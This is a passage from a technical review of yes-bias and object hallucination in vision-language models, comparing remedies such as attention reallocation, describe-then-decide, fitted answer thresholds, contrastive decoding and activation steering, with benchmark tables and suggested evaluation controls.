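Expectations probably contribute to false alarms about plausible objects, since models most often invent objects that are common or that usually appear with others in the image. Expectations can't easily explain the Winoground results, though, because they would favor the more plausible of two captions, and LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted nearly all the captions, right or wrong. Trust in the prompt is also a doubtful explanation for the POPE results, because "Is there a refrigerator in the image?" mentions a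 refrigerator without claiming that there is one.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) also found, in *Believing Is Seeing*, that models weigh how clear the image is against how strong the expectation is. Blurring the image made models rely on it less, whether the expectation was weak or strong. The object that contradicted the expectation mattered most. Restoring only that object in a blurred image made models rely on the image more, while degrading an equal area elsewhere didn't change the decision. An evaluator can run the same check on a false alarm by blurring the place where the object would be expected and then an equal area elsewhere.

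### Moving attention away from the system tokens

A language model uses attention to combine information from different parts of its input. At each layer, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Many researchers have blamed hallucination on too little attention to the image. In January 2026, Chan and colleagues tested the alternative explanation that tokens with little useful content take attention away from both the image and the question.

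They divided the input into three groups. System tokens are everything before the image, including a marker for the start of the text and a general instruction. Image tokens represent patches of the image, and text tokens are the user's question. Earlier studies had found that system tokens often receive more than 70% of the attention, much of it going to tokens that carry almost no meaning.

Without retraining LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chan and colleagues changed the attention in the last eight of its language model's 32 layers. They set all attention to system tokens to zero and redistributed it to the image and the text in proportion to what each already had. If the system tokens had 70%, the image 20% and the text 10%, the image would end up with 20 + 70 × 20/30 = 66.7% and the text with 33.3%.

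The table gives the results before and after the change. Each test consists of pairs of similar prompts with opposite answers, and paired accuracy is the share of pairs with both answers right. The last column is calculated from the accuracies and yes-rates, and the others are in per cent:

| Test | Right answer is yes | Yes-rate | Accuracy | Paired accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34.1 | 44.7 → 32.6 | 83.7 → 88.4 | 78.6 → 84.7 | 2.2 → 2.3 |
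| HallusionBench | 42.2 | 89.8 → 59.6 | 45.6 → 53.3 | 9.8 → 19.1 | 0.2 → 0.3 |
| MME | 50.0 | 42.3 → 29.0 | 79.0 → 72.8 | 30.8 → 21.5 | 1.7 → 1.6 |
| NaturalBench | 50.0 | 85.7 → 66.7 | 60.2 → 66.0 | 21.6 → 34.6 | 1.0 → 0.9 |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0 | 92.0 → 85.7 | 57.5 → 62.8 | 15.2 → 25.9 | 1.6 → 1.5 |
| Winoground | 50.0 | 95.4 → 75.4 | 53.4 → 57.9 | 7.4 → 19.5 | 0.8 → 0.5 |

A model with 79% accuracy gets both answers right in at least 58% of pairs, so MME's paired accuracy must have been calculated from only some of its pairs.

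Accuracy rose on five of the six tests. Deleting the system attention without giving it to the image and text left the yes-rate on HallusionBench at 89.3%, and doubling the attention to the image in selected parts of the model left it at 88.2%. Chan and colleagues conclude that late attention to system tokens contributes to yes-bias by taking attention away from both the image and the question.

The model became less willing to say yes, but there is little sign that it got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The d' values hardly changed on five of the tests and fell on Winoground, although they are imprecise where the model says yes to nearly everything. Chan and colleagues didn't compare their method with simply raising the threshold for yes, which might have had a similar effect.

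Two of their other checks also suggest that the bias is in the answer word rather than in perception. On NaturalBench questions that offer options A and B, the change raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% to 69.3%. When they asked the model whether a picture of a pizza topped with strawberries showed a normal scene, the change turned its answer from yes to no, but its explanation called the topping untypical both times.

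### Why text gained more than the image

Chan and colleagues also moved all the attention from one group of tokens to just one other. These are the results on HallusionBench, in per cent:

| Attention moved | Accuracy | Paired accuracy | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 9.8 | 89.8 |
| System to text | 58.0 | 23.3 | 39.1 |
| System to image | 51.5 | 15.1 | 65.8 |
| Text to image | 47.2 | 10.2 | 83.4 |
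| Image to text | 45.5 | 9.5 | 89.7 |

Giving the attention to the text worked better than giving it to the image. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model also neglects the details of the question. That makes sense for tests like SugarCrepe, where two captions for the same image may differ by a single word, such as "striped-and-spotted" in a caption about two zebras.

The size of the gain on HallusionBench is misleading, however. The right answer is no for 57.8% of the prompts, so always answering no would score about as well as the best transfer, which scored 58.0%. Moving attention to the text also lowered the yes-rate the most, and a lower yes-rate helps on any test where the model says yes far too often.

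The comparison between system-to-image and text-to-image transfers isn't quite fair either. If system tokens hold most of the attention, transferring all of theirs to the image moves much more weight than transferring all of the text's. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically test smaller transfers.

### Why MME got worse

On MME, moving attention from the system tokens to the text lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 61.3%. Chan and colleagues attribute this to MME's questions, which are often about a whole scene, a landmark or a type of artwork, so a coarse impression may be enough to answer them. The other tests depend on small differences. In their view, attention to system tokens encourages coarse impressions, and the model answers yes by default when these don't settle the question. In support, they found that the model's internal representations of image and text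 became less alike after the change.

A simpler explanation is that the model already answered yes too rarely on MME, 42.3% of the time, although half the correct answers are yes. Anything that lowered the yes-rate further was likely to reduce its accuracy.

The POPE results fit both explanations. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1% on the adversarial questions, slipped from 88.0% to 87.8% on the popular ones and fell from 90.4% to 88.7% on the random ones. The adversarial questions require the closest look at the image, but the model also answered yes to them most often, 57.9% of the time. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need questions about fine details on which the model already leans towards no. If the problem is coarse impressions, moving the attention should still help on those questions.

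### How far the result carries to other models

LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B has the same language model as LLaVA-1.5-7B but better training, and it responded similarly on most tests. Its accuracy rose from 47.6% to 52.9% on HallusionBench and from 55.4% to 58.8% on Winoground. On MME, its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 40.6%, well below the 50% it would get by always answering no.

The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B gained less than a point on every test, and its yes-rate on Winoground rose from 74.4% to 79.3%. But moving the system attention only to the image raised its accuracy on HallusionBench from 50.9% to 61.3%. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy never changed by more than 0.3 points. Chan and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-VL may already distribute its attention more efficiently because its image encoder and language model were trained together. So far, late system attention looks like a cause of yes-bias in some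 LLaVA models, with little evidence that it matters in other families.

### Whether yes/no questions draw attention away from the object

Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tinted Frames*, found an attention problem in the middle layers and linked it to the form of the question. They used GPT-5.1 to rewrite the same questions as open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the area containing the relevant object received 19% of the attention for open-ended questions and about 12% for yes/no ones. Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V each lost more than 15% of their correct open-ended answers when the format changed.

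Fan and colleagues also steered attention back towards the open-ended pattern, and they conclude that misplaced attention is the main cause of the lost accuracy. Even if they are right, weaker attention to an object explains why a model makes mistakes, but not why it makes them by answering yes.

Wrong answers also don't always come with less attention to the image. Jayakumar and Thilak found that, on 3,000 POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B attended more to the image when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, by almost half a standard deviation. Attending to the image doesn't necessarily cause the errors, since the model may attend more to it when a question is hard. But the result makes low image attention an unreliable sign of a false alarm.

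### When the descriptions are right and the answer is wrong

Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, tested whether models fail to extract visual information or fail to use it. They gave eight open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 670 questions about whether two things in a photograph had the same color or material. Both things are in the image, so the model doesn't have to detect an absence.

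They also asked about each thing separately, for example "What is the color of the frisbee?", and counted the two replies as the same only if the words were identical. InternVL3 wrongly denied that a frisbee and a dress had different colors, but described the frisbee as white and the dress as red.

Across the eight models, the descriptions gave the right answer in 66.3% of the 1,679 cases where the direct answer was wrong. In 203 of the remaining cases, a description was missing. Where both descriptions were available, they were right about 75% of the time.

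Those figures slightly overstate how accurately the models recognized what was in the photographs. The rule answers "different" whenever the two words differ, so it can be right even when a description is wrong. Wu and Latecki checked the corrected answers against the photographs' annotations and found that both descriptions matched in 71.6% of cases. In some of the other cases, the models probably used reasonable alternative words.

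In their direct answers, five models leaned towards "different" and three towards "same". Qwen3.5-9B correctly judged 97.0% of the pairs that differed but only 25.6% of those that were the same. InternVL3.5-8B correctly judged 51.8% of the differing pairs and 76.2% of the matching ones.

To give the models a better view, Wu and Latecki then cut out the two things for 600 of the questions, enlarged them and showed them side by side. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, from 68.2% to 69.3%. Drawing boxes around the things in the original photograph lowered it by 5.3 points. Deciding from the descriptions alone, without the image, raised accuracy by 15.6 points, to 83.8%.

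They also gave the descriptions back to the models and repeated the question, to see whether the models would use them. They left out LLaVA-1.5, which couldn't reliably compare two written values. For the other seven models, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.9% when the descriptions came with the photograph, to 86.3% with a plain gray image and to 88.1% with no image. The prompts for the photograph and the gray image had identical wording, so wording can't explain the difference between those two results.

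When given the photograph, the models followed their descriptions 92.2% of the time if the descriptions agreed with their original answer, and 78.7% of the time if they didn't. Wu and Latecki conclude that the bias enters when a model decides with the image as input. The experiment supports this for comparisons of color and material, but doesn't establish why the photograph has this effect.

### Describing first and deciding without the image

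Wu and Latecki turned this into a correction method called D³, for "Describe, Don't Decide". It needs no training and has three steps:

1. Ask the model to describe each thing separately, with the image but without the original question.
2. Decide from the two descriptions without the image, using either the fixed rule or the model itself.
3. Average the resulting probabilities with those of the direct answer. If a description is missing, keep the direct answer.

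The average weights both equally: p = ½ p_direct + ½ p_descriptions. With the fixed rule, p_descriptions is always 0 or 1, so in practice the final answer matches the rule's answer whenever the rule gives one.

They tested the method on 957 comparison questions, including 287 that it left unchanged because the question didn't name two separate things. The last two columns show how often a model contradicted itself on the 670 questions by giving the same reply to "same?" and "different?" versions. All figures are in per cent:

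| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, D³ | Contradictions, direct | Contradictions, D³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.9 | 77.4 | 91.6 | 1.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.8 | 81.4 | 23.1 | 0.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 73.5 | 84.3 | 22.4 | 0.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.7 | 82.3 | 23.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 75.8 | 88.2 | 39.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.0 | 82.8 | 24.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.4 | 85.0 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
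| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.2 | 84.5 | 21.2 | 15.2 |
| Average | 72.4 | 83.2 | 31.4 | 3.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL gained the least because it replied "cannot tell" for 46% of the things it was asked to describe. With descriptions from InternVL2.5, its accuracy rose to 89.0%. In all, the method corrected 1,113 answers and made 283 correct answers wrong.

Three quarters of the 670 pairs differed, but the gain doesn't come from answering "different" more often, because accuracy rose on both kinds of pair: from 58.0% to 71.0% on pairs that were the same and from 72.2% to 88.6% on pairs that differed. When Wu and Latecki instead used the test answers to choose the best thresholds for each model and type of question, overall accuracy reached 83.0%, but accuracy on pairs that were the same fell to 31.1%.

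Other remedies helped much less. Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 2.8 points but took about 22 times as long as a direct answer, while D³ took 2.8 times as long. Having the models describe the things and then answer in the same reply, with the image still in view, raised accuracy by 0.1 points.

D³ also improved every model on nine other sets of questions, about attributes, counts and positions. For some of these sets, the descriptions came from another model or a measuring tool. The gains on those sets show that deciding from good descriptions works, but they don't show that the answering model had itself detected the relevant details in the image.

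### Where the explanations conflict

Fan and colleagues agree with Wu and Latecki that models often answer correctly in open form but wrongly when they have to choose, though they disagree about the cause. Enlarged cutouts leave models little else to look at but added only about a point, which suggests that misplaced attention is not the main problem. However, Fan and colleagues found the greatest inconsistency in questions about counting and spatial relations, so attention may matter more there than in comparisons of color.

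The contradictions in the table above, like Dong and colleagues' reversed questions about tools, distinguish a lean towards a conclusion from a preference for a word. Qwen3.5-9B strongly favored "different" but contradicted itself on only 5.7% of the questions, so its lean was towards a conclusion. LLaVA-1.5-7B contradicted itself on 91.6%, which suggests a preference for a particular reply. The prompt labelled yes as option A and no as option B, so the preference could be for a letter instead of a word. A preference for the word "yes" would fit LLaVA-1.5-7B's high yes-rates on Winoground and SugarCrepe, where it can barely tell right captions from wrong ones.

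The two studies of comparisons and question formats don't establish why a model reports a refrigerator that isn't there. D³ doesn't apply to such questions, and adapting it would be difficult because "What color is the refrigerator?" already implies that there is one. A fairer test would ask a neutral question, like "What is next to the sink?", and check whether the model names a refrigerator. If it doesn't, but still says yes when asked directly, its perception is probably not the main problem. Researchers can also check whether the object's absence can be detected in the model's internal activity.

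## Moving the answer without retraining

The simplest way to change how often a model answers yes is to add a constant b to every yes/no margin m. The model then answers yes whenever m + b is above zero. A negative b turns the least certain yeses into noes, and a positive b does the reverse. This requires only the model's scores for yes and no, so there is no need to retrain the model or run it a second time.

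Adding a constant to every margin leaves their order unchanged, so it can't help a model tell present objects from absent ones. It can still remove many errors if the model leans strongly toward yes. If InstructBLIP's margins for present and absent objects form two equally wide bell curves, moving the threshold to the midpoint between them would raise its accuracy on the adversarial questions in the 2023 POPE study from 74.4% to about 79%. Its false-alarm rate would fall from 45% to 21%, and its hit rate from 93% to 79%.

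### Fitting the constant on held-out questions

The constant has to come from questions that don't count towards the final score:

1. Split the labelled questions into two halves by image, so that all the questions about one photograph are in the same half.
2. Record the margin for every question in the first half, with the same prompt and readout that the model will have in use.
3. Try a range of constants, such as −6 to 6, and calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each. Keep the constant with the best balanced accuracy.
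4. Apply that constant to the second half and report both rates there.

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, fitted constants this way over five random splits, using each half for both fitting and testing. The measure used to choose the constant also matters. *BTS* (2026), which corrects answers by comparing them with answers given without the image, chose its settings on 600 adversarial POPE questions and tested them on other questions, but it chose them by F1, which rewards extra yeses.

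One constant may not suit every kind of question. Pham and Schott found that InstructBLIP answered yes too often to questions about objects and too rarely to questions about their attributes, so it would need a separate constant for each.

### When yes is rarer, or one mistake costs more

A constant fitted on a balanced test is wrong for a setting where most answers are no. If the margin is a correct log-odds, it is the sum of two parts: the evidence from the image and the log-odds that the answer is yes before anyone looks. Only the second part changes with the mix of questions. If the share of true yeses goes from π₁ to π₂, the new margin is

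m + ln(π₂ / (1 − π₂)) − ln(π₁ / (1 − π₁)).

Lowering the assumed prior probability of yes from 50% to 10% subtracts ln 9, or 2.20, from the margin, which is the log-odds of yes over no. A margin of 1.5, or an 82% chance of yes, becomes −0.70, or 33%, so the answer changes to no.

On adversarial POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hit rate of 78.3% and a false-alarm rate of 12.1%. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 questions had the answer yes, it would give about 78 correct yeses and 109 false alarms, so only 42% of its yeses would be right. Its accuracy would be 87%, less than the 90% it could get by always answering no. Assuming equally wide curves, the best threshold for this mix would give about 44 correct yeses and 16 false alarms. Then 73% of its yeses would be right and its accuracy would be 93%, but the model would miss more than half of the objects that are there.

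The formula assumes that the margins are calibrated and that the present and absent objects are otherwise like those in the test. If a model's margins are twice as large as they should be, the right amount to subtract is 4.40, unless temperature scaling shrinks the margins first. Fitting the constant directly for the new mix, by counting each yes-question in the held-out set as 0.2 questions and each no-question as 1.8, works even if the margins aren't calibrated.

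Unequal losses move the threshold in the same way. If a false alarm has loss C_F and a miss has loss C_M, answering yes has the lower expected loss when the log-odds of yes are above ln(C_F / C_M). If false alarms are five times as bad as misses, the threshold is 1.61, so the model should answer yes only when the probability of yes is above 83%. If misses are nine times as bad as false alarms, the threshold is −2.20, which exactly cancels the correction for going from 50% to 10% true yeses. This adjustment should change only the answer, and the confidence shown to the user should come from the margin before it, because the harm of a mistake doesn't affect how likely the object is to be there.

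### Letting the model answer without the image

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models*, set the correction without labelled questions. They asked the model the same question with and without the image, then divided each answer's probability with the image by its probability without it. For a yes/no question, this gives the same answer as subtracting the margin without the image from the margin with it. If the margin is 0.8 with the image and 1.2 without it, the corrected margin is −0.4 and the answer is no.

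For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised the combined score on MME's object and attribute questions from 573 to 650, but lowered the score on its reasoning questions from 318 to 303. Zhang and colleagues also tried noise and blank images, which didn't help consistently.

Unlike a constant, this correction varies by question, so it could improve discrimination. But it requires the model to answer questions about a missing image, which some models refuse to do. It also assumes that yes and no should be equally likely before the model sees the image, which is true of POPE but of few real uses.

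### How contrastive decoding is supposed to work

Contrastive decoding also runs the model twice, once on the real input and once on a degraded version. It then combines the two scores for every possible next word w:

score(w) = (1 + α) × real(w) − α × degraded(w)

The strength α is usually 1. Three well-known versions differ in what they degrade:

- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image.
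- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image but puts a misleading instruction before the question.
- Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that receive little attention in the early layers.

The theory is that a model with a poor view of the image relies more on what it expects from language, so the degraded run shows its hallucinations and the subtraction removes them. Suppose a kitchen has no refrigerator, but when asked if there is one, the model scores yes 0.6 above no. With a noisy image, it relies more on its expectations about kitchens, and the margin rises to 1.8. Contrastive decoding then gives a margin of 2 × 0.6 − 1.8 = −0.6, so the model correctly answers no.

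If the noise makes the model less inclined to say yes, the same formula pushes the answer toward yes. With a degraded margin of −1.8, the result is 2 × 0.6 + 1.8 = 3.0, a much stronger yes. The method answers yes when the real margin is above α/(1 + α) times the degraded margin. At the usual strength, α = 1, the threshold for each question is half its degraded margin.

### The gains followed the yes-rate

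Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argued that contrastive decoding doesn't work as intended. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on POPE questions about COCO and GQA photographs. The last three columns follow from the reported accuracies and yes-rates, and all but d' are in per cent:

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
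|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Unmodified | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| | SID | 87.9 | 42.3 | 80.2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| GQA, adversarial | Unmodified | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| | VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 | 1.7 |
| | SID | 79.9 | 57.8 | 87.7 | 27.9 | 1.7 |

Both methods made the model answer yes more often on both sets. Accuracy rose on COCO, where the model had leaned towards no, and fell on GQA, where it had leaned towards yes. False alarms, which these methods are supposed to prevent, increased every time. Neither set shows any improvement in discrimination. The lower d' on COCO doesn't prove that the model got worse at telling present objects from absent ones, since d' can change with the threshold when the two curves differ in width.

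In the degraded runs on the COCO questions, the model answered yes only 28.2% of the time with VCD's noisy images and 23.6% with SID's reduced ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that the noise hides objects, so the model answers no. Subtracting these runs' lower margins pushes the final answer towards yes.

They also tried two crude ways to get more yeses. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no differed by less than a cutoff τ. With only two possible answers, that second rule is the same as adding ln((1 + τ)/(1 − τ)) to every margin, so a cutoff of 0.4 adds 0.85. These are the accuracies on COCO, in per cent:

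| Method | 7B, random | 13B, random | 7B, adversarial | 13B, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified LLaVA-1.5 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 89.2 | 81.9 | 83.8 |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6 | 90.2 | 83.7 | 84.5 |
| Close calls changed to yes | 89.6 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 83.9 |

Changing close calls to yes beat VCD in all four columns. The prompt beat VCD in three but did worse for the 7B model on random questions, where it raised the yes-rate by only 1.0 point, compared with 7.0 points for the 13B model. A prompt is therefore an unreliable substitute for a constant when a company doesn't release its model's scores.

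Yin and colleagues conclude that the gains have nothing to do with reducing hallucination. Matching accuracies alone can't establish that, because two methods can reach the same total by correcting different answers. But the match does show that VCD's higher score on COCO isn't evidence of better perception.

### Greedy decoding against sampling

Many papers on contrastive decoding compare it with sampling, which picks each answer at random according to its probability. If a model assigns 91.2% to "no" and 8.8% to "yes", greedy decoding always produces "no", while sampling produces "yes" about one time in eleven. Sampling therefore adds errors that are unrelated to the image.

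Contrastive decoding usually comes with a plausibility constraint that removes these errors. It discards any word whose probability is less than β times the top word's, where β is often 0.1. In the example, the 8.8% for "yes" is less than a tenth of the 91.2% for "no", so only "no" remains. With two possible answers and β = 0.1, the constraint discards the less likely one whenever the margin is more than 2.30 from zero.

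Yin and colleagues tested the constraint without the contrastive part. These are LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracies on COCO, in per cent:

| Method | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6 | 80.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 85.4 | 81.8 |
| Sampling with VCD, including the constraint | 87.8 | 81.1 |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 83.6 |
| Greedy decoding with VCD | 88.6 | 81.9 |

They say the constraint accounts for nearly all of the reported gains. That fits the results on adversarial questions, where the constraint alone did better than full VCD. On random questions, the constraint accounts for only 1.8 points of VCD's 4.2-point gain, and the higher yes-rate probably explains much of the rest. Compared with greedy decoding, VCD gains only 1.5 points on random questions and does worse on adversarial ones.

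Zhang and colleagues warned in 2024 that sampling settings could distort comparisons. Tuning the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average F1 on POPE from 79.5 to 84.0.

### What the correction does inside the model

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026), Bendre, Gupta and colleagues examined how the correction affects individual answers. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs and recorded its internal activity at every layer for both the real and the degraded input.

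First they checked whether the model had the information needed for a useful correction. They trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict whether the object was in the image. By layer 8 of 32, the classifier's AUROC was 0.958, so whether the object was present could be read from the model long before it produced its answer. That figure may be too high, because POPE's three splits share their yes-questions. Unless all copies of a question were kept together in either the training set or the test set, the classifier was tested on many questions it had been trained on.

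They then looked at the questions that the model answered yes. The object was absent in about 260 of these cases and present in 3,453. The contrastive shift is the margin with the real input minus the margin with the degraded one. To correct false alarms, it should be negative when the object is absent. In this table, the AUROC measures how well the shift separates the false alarms from the correct yeses. The last column gives the accuracy when every question gets the method's average shift instead of its own:

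| Method | Average shift, false alarms | Average shift, correct yeses | False alarms pushed towards yes | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy, average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% | 0.523 | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| ICD | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% | 0.639 | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| SID | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% | 0.691 | 85.89% | 86.43% |

VCD pushed 96.5% of the false alarms further towards yes, about as hard as it pushed the correct answers. These results exaggerate its general push because they cover only questions answered yes. Those answers start with high margins, which almost any damage to the image will lower. Across all questions, the average shift was +1.23. But the false alarms are the answers VCD would have to correct, and the reported accuracies and yes-rates imply that it raised the false-alarm rate from 5.7% to 13.2%.

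SID's shift carries some information about whether a yes is correct, so the claim that it carries almost none goes too far. Bendre and colleagues point out that the difference between false alarms and correct yeses explains less than 3% of the variation in the shift. But only 7% of the yeses were false alarms, and with groups that uneven, even an AUROC of 0.69 corresponds to about 3%. SID still uses this information poorly, since giving every question the same average shift worked better.

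The best constant was +0.84, which gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.89% for SID. Bendre and colleagues chose it using the test questions, which gives it a small unfair advantage. But the average shifts in the last column didn't depend on the answers, and two of the three still beat the methods they came from.

This constant moves answers towards yes, so it does not correct yes-bias. It helps because LLaVA-1.5-7B answers yes to only 41.2% of these questions, while POPE labels 50% of them yes. Under Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels, yes is the right answer to only about 43%, so much of the gain may come from matching wrong labels.

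The internal analysis covers one older model and one test. Bendre and colleagues also tested captions, with two newer models as well. These are the shares of captions with at least one hallucinated object, in per cent:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
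| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for all three. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing VCD's adjustments with random numbers of similar size lowered the share from 57.2% to 51.4%.

### Whether other versions work better

In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offer the closest thing to a defence of contrastive decoding. They agree that yes-bias can inflate POPE scores, but find that some versions of the method do favour objects that are really there. To rule out yes-bias, they asked models to choose the object in a photograph from five options, one of them correct, and checked whether the contrastive adjustment raised the correct object's score relative to the average of the others.

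The table gives these results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, after a separate POPE test of the same methods. AvisC is another version, which degrades the visual input according to the attention each part receives. All figures except d', which follows from the two rates, are in per cent:

| Method | POPE hit rate | POPE false-alarm rate | d' | Adjustment favours the correct object | Five-option accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
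| Unmodified | 74.4 | 8.1 | 2.05 | | 71.1 |
| VCD | 76.6 | 10.4 | 1.99 | 41.6 | 69.2 |
| ICD | 72.9 | 7.0 | 2.08 | 93.6 | 77.5 |
| SID | 78.3 | 8.9 | 2.13 | 74.7 | 81.5 |
| AvisC | 76.0 | 7.0 | 2.18 | 98.3 | 83.1 |

AvisC found more of the present objects and raised fewer false alarms. A constant can't do both. The improvement in d' is small, but AvisC also favoured the correct objects in the other three models Chen and colleagues tested. ICD's result was less reliable. With InstructBLIP-13B, ICD favoured the correct object only 5.6% of the time, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

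The five-option accuracies probably overstate the benefit, because Chen and colleagues measured them with sampling. Suppose the correct object's logit is higher than that of the only other likely option by 1.0 with the real image and by 0.5 with the degraded one. Contrastive decoding widens the lead to 1.5, which raises the chance of sampling the correct object from 73% to 82%, but greedy decoding would choose that object with either lead. A comparison with greedy decoding would show how much of AvisC's 12-point gain remains.

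VCD did badly here too, although a bias towards yes could not affect the answers to these questions. When Chen and colleagues tripled VCD's strength, its accuracy fell from 69.2% to 63.3%, while AvisC's rose from 83.1% to 87.2%. The evidence against VCD is therefore strong, but it doesn't apply to every method that compares two runs.

### Applying the same check to CAST

*CAST* changes the model's internal activity directly. It uses 1,000 examples to compare LLaVA-1.5-7B's activity when describing an image with its activity when answering other questions. It then averages the difference for each attention head, one of the many small units that control where the model attends. When the model answers a new question, CAST adds this average difference, multiplied by 1.5, to the 100 heads that best distinguish the two kinds of request.

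The paper reports hits and false alarms on two POPE splits, each with 1,500 questions of either kind:

| Split | Version | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Unmodified | 1,360 | 274 | 86.2% | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| | CAST | 1,277 | 120 | 88.6% | 2.45 | +0.18 |
| Random | Unmodified | 1,340 | 197 | 88.1% | 2.36 | −0.06 |
| | CAST | 1,290 | 83 | 90.2% | 2.68 | +0.26 |

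On the popular split, the shift towards answering no accounts for most of the drop in false alarms but hardly any of the gain in accuracy. If the criterion had changed and d' had not, accuracy would have been about 86.3%, almost the same as before.

Comparing CAST with the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B in Jayakumar and Thilak's token audit supports a real improvement. On the popular split, both leaned towards no and gave similar numbers of false alarms (120 for CAST and 112 for the unmodified model), but CAST had 1,277 hits to the unmodified model's 1,191. On the random split, some of CAST's higher d' may come from the shift itself, because the unmodified model had a d' of 2.72 in the token audit, where it leaned further towards no.

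CAST's gain is smaller than the paper's main results suggest. The paper's main table compares CAST with sampling and reports an improvement of 6.4 points on the popular split, from 81.9% to 88.3%. The counts above give an improvement of only 2.4 points because their baseline is higher, at 86.2%, close to the 85.8% that Yin and colleagues got with greedy decoding. CAST's developers also chose its two settings on POPE's adversarial split, which has the same photographs and yes-questions as the other two splits. They report gains on other tests with the same settings, but measuring the POPE gain fairly would require new photographs.

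### Controls for any claimed remedy

The same controls apply to moving attention between tokens, deciding from descriptions, or any other way of changing a model's answers:

- Use greedy decoding as the baseline, with the same prompt, numerical precision and readout for both versions.
- Fit a constant on other photographs so that the unmodified model has the same yes-rate as the remedy, then compare accuracy. Lee did this for four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with extra training against hallucination. One of them, RLAIF-V, scored 81.7% on adversarial questions, down from 85.1%. With a constant that gave it RLAIF-V's yes-rate, the original model scored within 0.2 points of it and gave the same answer to 96.5% of the questions.
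- If the remedy adjusts each answer separately, replace the adjustments with their average, and then with random numbers of similar size. If accuracy doesn't fall, the individual adjustments weren't helping.
- Test each part of the remedy alone, as Yin and colleagues did with the plausibility constraint.
- Include one set of questions on which the model leans towards yes and another on which it leans towards no. A remedy that only moves the threshold will usually help on one and do harm on the other.
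- Choose all settings on photographs outside the test, and check the labels of the answers that change.
- Report hits and false alarms before and after, along with how many wrong answers the remedy corrected and how many right answers it spoiled.
- Report the running time. In *CAST*'s measurements, VCD took 1.6 times as long as the unmodified model to produce the first word, which is all that a yes/no answer needs. A constant adds practically nothing.

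## Training on questions whose answer is no

Instead of adjusting a model's answers with a constant, which leaves the model itself unchanged, many researchers have tried to remove the lean towards yes by changing the training data. They hypothesise that models say yes too often because their training instructions mostly describe what is in the image. A model that imitates its training data also learns how often each answer is correct. If 90% of the yes/no answers are yes, a model that gets no useful evidence from an image should have a margin of about ln 9, or 2.2, in favour of yes. Training on equal numbers of yes and no answers should bring that margin to zero.

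LLaVA-1.5 is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that imbalanced training data causes yes-bias. *VaPR*, by Wadhawan and colleagues, describes LLaVA-1.5's training set as mostly affirmative, yet LLaVA-1.5-7B usually answers yes to fewer than half of the POPE questions. If imbalance does cause yes-bias, it must affect some kinds of question more than others. As late as January 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that earlier work had made only "tentative references" to imbalanced data as the cause.

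### The first large set of negative instructions

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, noticed that most models of the time had learned only from positive instructions. They had GPT-4 write more than 400,000 positive and negative ones, a dataset they called LRV-Instruction. GPT-4 didn't see the images. For photographs from Visual Genome, it worked from captions of about 21 regions per image, with their positions. The negative instructions were of three kinds:

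- Some mentioned objects, activities or attributes that were not in the image.
- Some gave a real object the wrong attributes, such as the wrong clothes for a woman in the photograph.
- Some changed a fact in a caption, such as a name, date or event.

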